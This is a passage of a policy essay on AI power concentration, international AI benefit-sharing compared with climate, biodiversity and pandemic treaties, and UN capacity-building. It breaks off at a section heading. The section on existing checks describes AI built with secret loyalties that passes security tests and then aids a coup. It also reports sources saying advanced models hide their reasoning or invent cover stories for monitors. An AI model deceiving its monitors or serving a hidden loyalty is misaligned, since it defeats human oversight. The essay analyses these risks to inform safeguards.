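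The most striking case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

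The rest of the world got a confusing warning about the encryption flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December. The same day, one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, so a bank in Nairobi can't tell which of its systems to fix first. It can still move to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do by mid-2027.

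Telling only a few people at first was reasonable, because publishing the details before anyone had fixed the weaknesses would have helped criminals. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. There is no public evidence that it has exploited the weaknesses, but other governments have no way to check.

The episode is strong evidence that a few people can hold knowledge that matters to everyone, but weaker evidence that they can keep it to themselves for long. Two companies separately found weaknesses, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But even a short lead could do lasting harm if a spy agency used it to read old messages it had recorded.

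It is much less certain that any such lead is "decisive". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. AI could be different, because a leader could extend its lead by using AI to speed up research on weapons and on AI itself. Scher and colleagues judged the nearest Chinese developer to be about six months behind. A rival that close would have to fall much further behind before it could no longer counter the leader.

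The evidence suggests that AI's power to persuade people politically does not depend on concentrated capability. The United Nations panel reports that extra training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, but that people can adapt small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones. A government that wants to use AI for propaganda may therefore gain more from controlling television and social media than from owning the best model.

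### Would existing checks hold?

People who try to seize control of a state have usually needed many others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for such obedience.

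Forethought described three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its products, so that military robots would pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few executives or officials could have exclusive use of AI better than any human at strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could build up their power until nobody could stop them.

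All of this requires more capable AI than anyone is known to have. No army can yet do without soldiers, and Mills reports that even the companies' internal models do not surpass humans in virtually every field. A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Mills's sources say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them, so a system that seized power for someone might not hand it over. This should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might try anyway, risking a loss of human control as well as a dictatorship.

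Some ordinary checks are already weak. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American order of June 2026 on voluntary early access to frontier models puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives the government's technical standards institute only a consultative role, and keeps the process for deciding which models to cover classified. The order doesn't specify what officials should evaluate once they have access. Legislators, courts and foreign governments will therefore learn little from it.

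A presidential memorandum signed three days later orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This weakens a supplier's ability to refuse, which is one restraint on officials. The memorandum's supporters can answer that an elected government shouldn't need a company's permission to defend the country. They have a point, because a company with a veto over the army would also be a dangerous concentration of power. A law that defined the permitted uses, with judges to enforce it, would be safer than leaving the decision to either the government or the company.

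Employees are a better check for now. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the debates inside the companies, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. But employees can only leak what they know. If AI systems take over most of the research, a handful of people could run a project that once needed thousands, and fewer employees would know enough to leak.

### Could people undo it?

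*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could permanently lose power without a coup. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human work. For over a century, pay for labour has made up around 60% of US national output, and workers spend it on things they want. If AI did the work instead, that money would go elsewhere. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have little reason to care whether its citizens felt represented.

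Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and tried to vote for change, companies would make resistance harder by using their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. They consider the loss of human influence effectively irreversible. In their account, every past regime that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed because it depended on them, but a fully automated state might survive.

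Estimates of how soon this could happen depend on economic forecasts, which differ enormously. The United Nations panel cites a conservative estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. It also cites a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts treat technology as if it developed by itself. Jedlička also complains that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and imagine a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also act on what they expect. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expected AI to make them powerless might organise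 against it years before it could.

This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome. But strikes and protests work largely because employers and rulers need people's cooperation. Their past success is less reassuring about a time when that cooperation is no longer needed, so opposition would have to succeed before then. Jedlička doesn't promise a peaceful outcome either, and expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could by itself cause major social conflict.

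The risk of gradual disempowerment is also difficult to use as an argument for spreading AI more widely. Its main cause is competition, in which firms and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Fifty evenly matched AI powers might compete harder than two, and people everywhere could lose influence faster. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power might pass to the AI systems, in which case it would matter less how many humans owned them at the start.

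The four premises make the strongest case for concern about small groups inside a firm or government. Secrecy is greatest there, the checks depend on people whom AI could replace, and a group that had captured the state would control the courts and police that might otherwise remove it. The case is weaker for concentration among states, because the United States and China still restrain each other and both depend on suppliers abroad. It is weaker still for firms, as long as governments can seize their data centres. Nobody has a sound estimate of the probability in any of the three cases, but a danger this severe deserves precautions even if it is unlikely.

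### The danger of spreading capability

Giving more people access to dangerous AI capabilities creates another risk, because more people might misuse them or cause an accident. Wider access also does not reliably prevent coups. If anyone could download a model that could disable a country's communications, a plot that once needed a large organisation might need only a few people.

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose *n* governments, companies or groups each control a dangerous AI system, and each has the same independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that a single holder avoids disaster is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

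1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, the results are:

| Number of holders | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 91.8% |

To make fifty holders as safe as two, each would have to be about 25 times as careful, with a yearly chance of 0.02%.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same however many holders there are, but holders can watch and deter one another. A government that knows its rivals could detect an attack and retaliate has a reason not to launch one that a single dominant power lacks. Deterrence does much less to prevent accidents or attacks by people who don't expect to survive. More holders could also speed up the race and leave less time for testing, which would raise *p*.

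The holders' risks may not be independent either. If all fifty used copies of one model with the same hidden fault, their disasters would tend to happen together. The chance of at least one disaster would then be lower than the table suggests, but the damage could be much worse.

The formula also leaves out defence. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair the software. The United Nations panel reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Spreading such models may make everyone safer where repairs are quick, but a hospital that can't update its old machines will face more attackers and get little of the added protection.

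Most importantly, the formula leaves out the danger of concentration. Suppose the yearly chance that someone uses AI to seize lasting control is 8% with two holders, 1% with ten and zero with fifty. Combining this with the chance of an ordinary disaster gives a total yearly risk of about 8.9% for two holders, 5.8% for ten and 22.2% for fifty, so ten would be the safest of the three. But if the chance of a takeover with two holders were only 3%, their total risk would fall to 4.0% and two would be safest. The disagreement between people who fear concentration and people who fear spread is largely about these probabilities, which nobody knows.

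### Remedies that reduce both dangers

The calculation counts everyone who can use a dangerous system without supervision. That number can stay small even as more people benefit from AI and gain a say in how others use it.

Shared oversight is the most direct way to reduce the risk from concentrated AI capability. Inspectors who answer to different institutions could examine a company's strongest models, including those it never releases, and record who uses them and for what. Developers could be required to get approval from more than one of these institutions before running a dangerous model. Forethought also recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could not disable or take control of them all.

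Oversight has to cover internal use because, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding frontier models would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but it would give the companies' own staff an even larger advantage over everyone else. Having all the inspectors work for one government would not solve this, since power would move from executives to officials. At least some inspectors should answer to a legislature or to other countries. Every added inspector is another possible source of leaks, which is a reason to have them examine models on the developer's premises without taking copies away.

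Letting people use a monitored model without giving them its weights also helps. Developers could begin by extending early access to security models to the public teams that handle cyberattacks in developing countries. Local experts could then look for weaknesses in our bank in Nairobi before criminals found them. Access for legislatures, courts and the press would also reduce the advantage of a small group with exclusive use of the best AI.

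A country can gain access to AI without gaining control over it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, gives the example of a country that builds its own data centres but fills them with Nvidia chips and depends on American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The country has more AI than before, but foreign companies can still withdraw much of it. McNeil thinks a global fund that relied on gifts from those companies would leave countries similarly dependent. Contracts that protect users from political cut-offs would help, as would a choice of suppliers, but neither would let users see what a developer does with its strongest internal models.

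Joint public projects could spread control of AI as well as access to it. The United Nations panel suggests that developing advanced AI may now require coalitions of countries to pool their money, data and computing power. Several governments could own a system together and keep its weights in one secure place. The effect on the danger would depend on whether the project replaced existing efforts or added to them. If it raced against the American and Chinese companies, it would add one more holder of frontier AI. A project that stayed well behind the frontier would be safer and could still serve schools and clinics, but it would not counterbalance the leading developers.

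The project's voting rules would matter as much as its size. If a single director could order any use of the system, fifty member states would have funded the kind of concentration they feared. Requiring several members to agree before anyone used the most dangerous capabilities would make a takeover harder. It would also slow the response to a real attack, so members would need to agree on defensive uses in advance. Rules on sharing the benefits would be a separate matter, and environmental and health treaties offer some precedents for them.

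## Benefit-sharing demands and the climate, biodiversity and pandemic treaties

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three forms of benefit-sharing: sharing resources such as computing power and data, widening access to AI systems, and transferring part of the money AI brings in. The G77 has asked for all three, and for know-how. Ordinary trade already spreads some benefits, for instance when a clinic buys a cheap chatbot subscription. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this from deliberate sharing, such as the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits.

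People who want a duty to share benefits mostly look to climate law. The Global Digital Justice Forum asked the first Global Dialogue to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities as a "ground norm" of AI governance. It based this request on international solidarity and on the harm the digital economy has done to the South by extracting its resources. In July 2026 the forum and the Global South Alliance jointly made a similar demand. According to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026), they argued that AI depends on the South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water, and called for a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use.

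Others use climate institutions as a model or a warning. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests an AI hub modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps developing countries find and use climate technology. *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) quotes Wendy Hall, a member of the Advisory Body, as saying that without a global AI fund "we risk going down the same route as we did with climate change". The forum's submission doesn't mention the biodiversity or pandemic treaties, although these come closer to asking companies to pay.

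### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The principle that developed countries owe more than others dates from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Governments said these countries owe more because their societies put more pressure on the global environment and because they have more technology and money. The climate convention of the same year lists the countries that must provide finance, mostly the OECD members of the time. Other countries may provide it voluntarily. The list has hardly changed since and still omits China, which now emits more carbon dioxide than any other country.

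Governments are still arguing about who belongs on such lists. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the hardest part of the talks at the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan in October 2026 was whether emerging economies should join the donors. Governments agreed that countries willing to join could "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference.

The same argument would start immediately in AI. A list of developed countries would exempt China, but a formula could avoid this. If countries paid in proportion to their share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, the United States would pay 75% of the cost and China 15%, according to the Scientific Panel's figures. China has supported the G77's calls for finance, but it might be less willing to support a formula that made it the second-largest contributor.

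The forum's submission does not specify who would have which obligations. A modest version might require every state to report serious AI incidents, while only states that host frontier developers would have to pay for testing and for helping other states.

### Climate finance

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, developed countries accepted a duty to help developing countries pay for cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, but the treaty doesn't set an amount for each country. Governments agree on a collective goal and each decides how much to give, so if the total falls short, it is hard to show that any one country has breached its duty.

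In 2009 developed countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, a goal they first met in 2022. *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026) reports that the total reached a record $136.7 billion in 2024. The new goal is $300 billion a year by 2035, which would require annual growth of about 7%. Governments also want public and private sources together to provide $1.3 trillion a year by then.

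These totals include private investment that public money attracted, and they count loans at face value. Loans made up nearly 89% of the Philippines' $1.96 billion climate and disaster risk portfolio, according to Eco-Business' *Philippines seeks adaptation grants at COP31*. A country that borrows to build a sea wall has to repay the money, even if it contributed very little to sea-level rise. A fund that offered loans for data centres would have the same drawback.

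Money for damage that nobody can now prevent has been much harder to raise. Governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage in 2022, after decades of pressure from small island states, and set it up a year later. Contributions are voluntary, and by late 2025 pledges totalled a little under $800 million. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the fund had yet to approve its first requests for money when the climate talks opened in Antalya in November 2026. After floods in Nepal and China in August, the fund's board had provisionally set aside $21.6 million to test taking requests outside the normal application period.

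In Antalya, the least developed countries wanted a text asking developed countries for new grants. Negotiators first replaced this with a general reference to adequate and predictable resources, then dropped that too. Even where a duty to pay exists on paper, the countries that owe the money can keep weakening its wording.

The older Adaptation Fund has a more reliable source of income, since it receives a share of the proceeds from international carbon trading as well as donations. A 2% share under the Kyoto Protocol brought in $222 million, compared with $1.9 billion in pledges by June 2026 (Thwaites, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*, 2026). The fund missed its yearly target of $300 million in 2023, 2024 and 2025. By 17 November, donors at the Antalya talks had pledged about $50 million (Lee, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, 2026). With a levy, a fund doesn't have to ask for donations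 every year, but its income depends on the market. Carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol lost most of their value after 2011, and a levy on AI computing would bring in less if the industry slumped.

### Plants, genetic data and the high seas

The Nagoya Protocol, which came into force in 2014 under the UN biodiversity convention, works more like a system of private contracts. It rests on each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources. Before a foreign company studies a plant's genes or chemistry, it normally needs the consent of the country of origin and an agreement on what it will give in return, such as royalties or a part in the research. Governments must check that companies under their jurisdiction have obeyed the source country's rules.

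There is no reliable global total of what these contracts have paid. One successful example, a 2019 agreement on rooibos tea, relies on South African law. The industry pays a levy of 1.5% of the price farmers receive to the San and Khoi peoples, whose knowledge of the plant helped to create the business. The first payment was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000. The sum matters to the communities involved, but the agreement took about nine years to negotiate and covers only one plant.

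The protocol also has a large gap, because a company that once needed a leaf may now need only its genetic sequence, which it can download from a public database without asking anyone. In 2024 governments responded with the Cali Fund, which invites companies that profit from such data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund's designers said it could raise $1 billion a year.

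By the end of 2025 the fund had received $1,000, all from the British company TierraViva AI. Its balance was $997 after $7 in interest and a $10 fee, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026 two more companies had brought total contributions to $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

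Payment is voluntary, and a company that pays gets no advantage over a competitor that doesn't. Governments could change this through national laws, but a policy adviser interviewed for the article knew of no country that had passed or was even discussing such a law. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money and whether governments will accept its certificates of payment. If governments don't accept them, a company that has paid the fund might get a second bill from the country where the organism lives.

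*Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the conference president's draft decision for the Convention on Biological Diversity's COP17, reaffirms the two rates and proposes a working group to develop the scheme. It would let the fund make payments before governments agree on a permanent formula for dividing the money, but only once the fund holds $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected by October. The draft also invites views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of genetic data. This question would be harder for an AI fund, because a company that trains a model on billions of web pages uses a little data from almost everyone.

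The 2024 decision on the Cali Fund already includes AI services related to genetic sequence data in its list of relevant sectors, so a company that trains a biological model on public sequences could be invited to pay into the fund.

Developed countries also missed their goal of providing at least $20 billion a year in public money for nature by 2025, according to Carbon Brief. It reports that delegates in Yerevan pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030.

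The high seas agreement, which came into force in January 2026, covers organisms in waters that belong to no country. Its parties must share samples and data, and developed countries must pay into a special fund. Until the parties agree on other terms, each pays an extra sum equal to half its contribution to the agreement's ordinary budget. This is a firmer obligation than anything in the Cali Fund, but the payments depend on a small administrative budget, not on what companies earn from the sea. The parties' first conference is due by January 2027, so the arrangement is still untested.

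### Pathogens and vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of new viruses, which often appear first in countries that can't make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that a foreign company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia objected that its own people probably wouldn't be able to afford the vaccine.

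The dispute led to a WHO framework on pandemic influenza in 2011. Companies that use WHO's network of flu laboratories pay a total of about $28 million a year. Manufacturers that receive samples also sign contracts with WHO, in which many have promised it a share of their vaccines in a future flu pandemic. These promises have not been tested in a severe pandemic.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend this approach to other diseases. Governments adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them. They would donate at least half of this and offer the rest at affordable prices.

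The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not in force. Governments can't sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and they missed their May 2026 deadline. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) describes two rival designs. African governments want source countries to keep control of samples and raw data, sharing them through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several levels of access.

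Both designs include binding contracts, so the dispute is mainly about when a company's duties begin and how much the annex should fix in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts under which enforceable duties would begin as soon as a user gets access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing the full duties on early research could slow it, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. Governments have since told their negotiators to produce "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes a purely voluntary scheme less likely.

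Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which germs count as "pathogens with pandemic potential", and that some delegations saw no reason to hurry. In November member states recommitted to finishing the agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

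### What poorer countries can withhold

The firmest promises tend to come where poorer countries control something that others need, but the pattern has exceptions.

| Arrangement | What poorer countries can withhold | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Climate finance | Cooperation in cutting their own emissions | $136.7 billion in 2024, much of it in loans |
| Loss and damage fund | Very little | Under $800 million in pledges by late 2025 |
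| Nagoya Protocol | Physical samples | Scattered contracts, some of which pay |
| Cali Fund | Very little, because the data is already public | $7,085 |
| High seas agreement | Consent to rules on protecting the ocean | A duty to pay, still untested |
| Influenza framework of 2011 | Virus samples | About $28 million a year and promises of vaccines |

The difference between physical samples and genetic sequences is especially relevant to AI. The same governments negotiated over both. They could refuse to hand over a leaf, but they could not take back a sequence once thousands of people had copied it. The comparison is imperfect because the Cali Fund is new and voluntary, and governments could still legally require companies to pay.

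Climate finance is the largest sum in the table, although poorer countries have little they can safely withhold. A country that threatened to burn more coal would also hurt itself. Donors pay partly because they benefit from emissions cuts abroad, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. More of the money goes to cutting emissions than to adaptation. The loss and damage fund, which mainly benefits recipient countries, has attracted far less. By the same logic, rich countries may pay more readily for computer security in Kenya, which also protects their own networks, than for a Kenyan research laboratory.

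In AI, poorer countries can offer data, minerals, markets, labour and political support. They have already lost control of most of their public data because developers have copied it from the web. Hospital records, recordings of less common languages and other unpublished data are easier to protect. A developer that wants a good medical model for West Africa may need fresh data from West African clinics, much as a vaccine maker needs each new strain. But few companies need any single country's data to build a frontier model, and a neighbouring country might sell similar data for less.

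Minerals provide more leverage, but only for a few countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled that year. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and AI chips need very little, so withholding it would mainly hurt carmakers.

A large country can also restrict access to its market. American models received about 93% of worldwide visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND estimate that Lean cites, so their makers have foreign customers to lose. A government could require companies to pay into a fund before selling to its ministries, but this could provoke retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and most G77 members depend more on access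 to larger markets than Canada does.

Labour is probably the weakest source of bargaining power. Companies need people to label data and check a model's answers, but they can move this work from Nairobi to Manila within weeks, and AI is taking over some of it. Workers in one country could demand higher pay only if workers elsewhere did the same, or if governments agreed on minimum standards.

Political support is the one asset that even the smallest state holds, and the high seas agreement suggests how states might use it. No country owned the organisms in international waters, but many richer governments wanted a way to create protected areas there, and developing countries insisted on negotiating benefit-sharing as part of the same package. Governments that want worldwide rules on frontier AI may have to accept a similar package. The tactic works only if those governments want the rules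 badly enough, and the United States currently opposes global governance of AI.

The United States has also stayed out of most of these arrangements. It never ratified the biodiversity convention, it has signed but not ratified the high seas agreement, and its withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and WHO took effect in January 2026. The treaties show that many states will accept a duty to share benefits, but they give little reason to expect that the United States, which has most of the world's frontier AI, would accept one.

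The countries with the most bargaining power have the least need to bargain as a group. A common fund would benefit a small state like Barbados most, but it depends on Congo and India passing up better deals they could make on their own.

### An AI company at the Cali Fund's rate

Secretary-General António Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for the proposed Global Fund for AI. He told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue.

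Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, reported revenue of about $403 billion and profit of about $132 billion for 2025. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% of revenue, it would pay

0.001 × $403 billion = $403 million

which is 13% of the target. Alphabet would need about seven and a half years to fill the fund alone, or seven or eight companies of its size could do so in one year. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was only about $13 billion, and it made a loss.

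| Company and basis | Yearly payment | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 0.1% of revenue | $403 million | 13% |
| Alphabet, 1% of profit | $1.32 billion | 44% |
| OpenAI, 0.1% of revenue | $13 million | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, 1% of profit | Nothing | 0% |

The choice between revenue and profit therefore matters a great deal. A charge on profit would raise more from Alphabet but nothing from a young company that spends all its income on chips, even if its models were powerful. Alphabet could also object that only its income from AI should count, since it earns most of its money from advertising. Accountants would then have to decide, for example, how much of the income from a search advertisement to attribute to the AI-written summary above it.

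Alphabet could easily afford this rate, so the difficulty is getting anyone to pay. In about twenty months, the Cali Fund collected roughly 0.0007% of the $1 billion its designers had mentioned for a single year. If an AI fund collected the same share, Alphabet's $403 million would shrink to less than $3,000. A voluntary fund could do better with support from governments or a few rich donors, but it shouldn't budget for corporate contributions until some country requires them.

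### Objections to the comparison

Critics of these parallels can point out that people build AI models, while plants and viruses occur in nature. A state has sovereign rights over the organisms on its territory, which give it a legal basis for demanding a share of the benefits, but it has no such right over a model that engineers built in California with private money. Supporters can reply that vaccines are also made, at great expense, and the Pandemic Agreement would still reserve part of the supply in return for samples. On this view, a claim to a share depends on whether others contributed something to the product.

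The reply works best for people whose contribution is easy to identify, such as data labellers or a community that recorded its language for a speech recogniser, and it supports a claim to better pay or royalties. It is a much weaker basis for payments to every developing country, since some contributed very little to any AI model. The case for paying those countries, which may include the ones that most need help, has to rest on solidarity.

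Responsibility for harm is also harder to assign for AI than for climate change. Scientists can estimate a country's past emissions in tonnes, but there is no comparable unit for harm from AI, and the same model may put a translator out of work and help a nurse. Even in climate law, where causes are easier to trace, governments stated in 2015 that the Paris Agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. But differentiated responsibilities don't depend wholly on blame, because the Rio Declaration treats a country's ability to help as a separate reason for it to owe more.

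Dropping blame makes it easier for donors to treat payments as charity and cut them when budgets are tight. The causal argument for differentiated responsibilities is stronger for frontier AI risk than for AI's benefits. Only a few companies build the models that might cause a catastrophe, so there is little doubt who creates the danger. Their home governments could reasonably owe more for testing, incident response and help to countries harmed by an accident they had no part in causing.

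The remaining objection is that sharing AI could spread dangerous capability. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* accepts that some forms of sharing would raise security concerns. Sharing money carries the least risk and sharing a frontier model's weights carries the most, but the safer forms leave recipients more dependent. The South Centre argues that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion", and it counts the ability to test and verify systems as part of that capability.

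Pandemic negotiators have not ruled out sharing virus samples, even though these can be dangerous too. Under both rival designs, a laboratory would have to accept binding rules on biosafety, permitted uses and onward transfer before it received a sample, and a permanent identifier would make the sample traceable. Similar terms could govern powerful AI models that several countries host together. They would work less well for models that anyone can download, since a person who copies the weights can remove the identifier.

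## Does UN-led capacity-building work?

Money, chips and models help a country only if people there can use them. Several UN agencies try to build the skills needed through courses for officials and studies of what each country lacks. Governments put capacity-building first when the UN consulted them before the Geneva Dialogue, so it matters a lot whether these programmes work.

Most of what the UN has published about its own capacity-building programmes concerns outputs, such as people trained and reports issued, which are easy to count at the end of a workshop. Outcomes, such as a law that courts enforce or a clinic that finds more tuberculosis cases, are harder to measure because they take years to appear and usually have several causes.

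### What the agencies offer

UNESCO's main tool is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure. A national team fills it in with UNESCO's help, and UNESCO publishes a country report with recommendations. By 2025 more than 60 countries had started or finished the assessment. UNESCO also runs a training programme on AI for the public sector.

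The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs aid projects in most developing countries, has an AI Landscape Assessment and an AI Readiness Assessment. These assess how well a government can use AI and help others to use it. They are easy to confuse with UNESCO's assessments.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, launched its AI Skills Coalition, an online course platform, in January 2025. ITU aimed to train 10,000 people through it in the first year.

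In his 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called such programmes promising but said they needed steadier funding and better coordination. The report gives no budget or evaluation results for any of them. It says the ITU coalition has 50 partners but doesn't give the number of learners.

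| Programme | Output | Outcome that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessments | Country reports | Laws and services that improve because of a report |
| UNDP assessments | Country reports | Ministries that choose better AI projects |
| ITU AI Skills Coalition | Enrolments and certificates | People who do their jobs better |
| UNESCO training for officials | Officials trained | Safer contracts and fewer failed purchases |

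Even output figures can mislead. Most people who enrol in open online courses never finish them, so the number enrolled can be several times the number who learned anything.

The one impressive outcome figure in the United Nations report A/79/966 is for a German programme, not a UN one. Germany's development agency trains policymakers in AI governance with a five-module course. According to the report, which cites no source for the figure, more than 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An official can't implement a national strategy alone, and if ten graduates from one ministry all claim the same strategy, it is counted ten times. Governments that send people on such a course are also likely to be writing a strategy already.

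According to the same report, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, where the UN most wants strategies, the figure was 84%, so about seven had one. Many of the countries with a strategy had no clear plan for carrying it out.

### Chile, from questionnaire to bill

Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment, in 2023. It already had a national AI policy from 2021. In May 2024 the government published an updated version with more on ethics and governance, and it sent Congress a bill to regulate AI according to risk. UNESCO presented both steps as following its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The lower house passed the bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

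This is a quick result by the standards of international organisations, but many other factors contributed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and governments around the world were rethinking their AI policies. Some Chilean legislators had introduced their own AI bill in April 2023, and the government's bill took its risk categories largely from the European Union's AI Act. Chile also passed a new data protection law in 2024, the kind of reform an assessor would want, but Congress had been working on it since 2017.

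My best guess would be unreliable without a comparison country, and nearly every plausible candidate in Latin America was also working with UNESCO.

The assessment probably gave a list of gaps and some outside backing to officials who already wanted to act. Chile might well have legislated without it, perhaps later or with less attention to ethics.

A patient or benefit claimant in Santiago won't notice a difference until the bill becomes law and is enforced. Chile is also an OECD member with functioning courts and good universities. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, wrote of AI in a UN statement that "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." Assessments probably also help most in such places, so Chile's progress is poor evidence of how much a questionnaire would help Chad.

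### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres's financing report is mainly about countries in Chad's position. It divides AI capacity into five tiers and matches each to the kind of funding a country can expect to attract.

| Tier | What a country typically has | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, little data, usually no strategy | Its own budget, aid, philanthropy |
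| 1: AI experimenters | A strategy, basic computing in universities, some pilots | Its own budget, aid, philanthropy |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or cluster, some start-ups | Development banks mixed with private and charitable money |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in business and public services | The same mix, with more private money |
| 4: AI developers | Its own foundation models and frontier research | Private investors and lenders |

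Private investors have little reason to fund the lowest tiers, because the returns are too low for the risk. Guterres therefore wants public and charitable money to give every tier 0 country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of basic skills, computing power, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. Each country would have a small local computing facility and rent the rest of its computing power over the internet. It could then try out AI in public services, write better-informed rules and send negotiators who understand the issues to international talks.

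The tiers are useful for matching countries to lenders but vague as a measure of progress. The description of tier 1 includes "a small but growing pool of AI professionals" but gives no number. The report also doesn't assign countries to tiers, so a donor could not use it to check whether Malawi had moved up a tier.

Guterres proposes a voluntary Global Fund for AI to pay for the minimum. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and run for two to four years. Donors, UN agencies and recipient representatives would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would publish its decisions and close once it met its goals.

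One option is to pay countries for results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. But health workers can count infections and deaths, and AI capacity has no equivalent measure. The United Nations report's example milestones, for a related scheme that would cancel debts in return for spending on AI, are a minimum of computing equipment, a set number of trained professionals and a finished strategy. These are all outputs, so a government could meet every target and still have no useful service.

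### What $3 billion would buy

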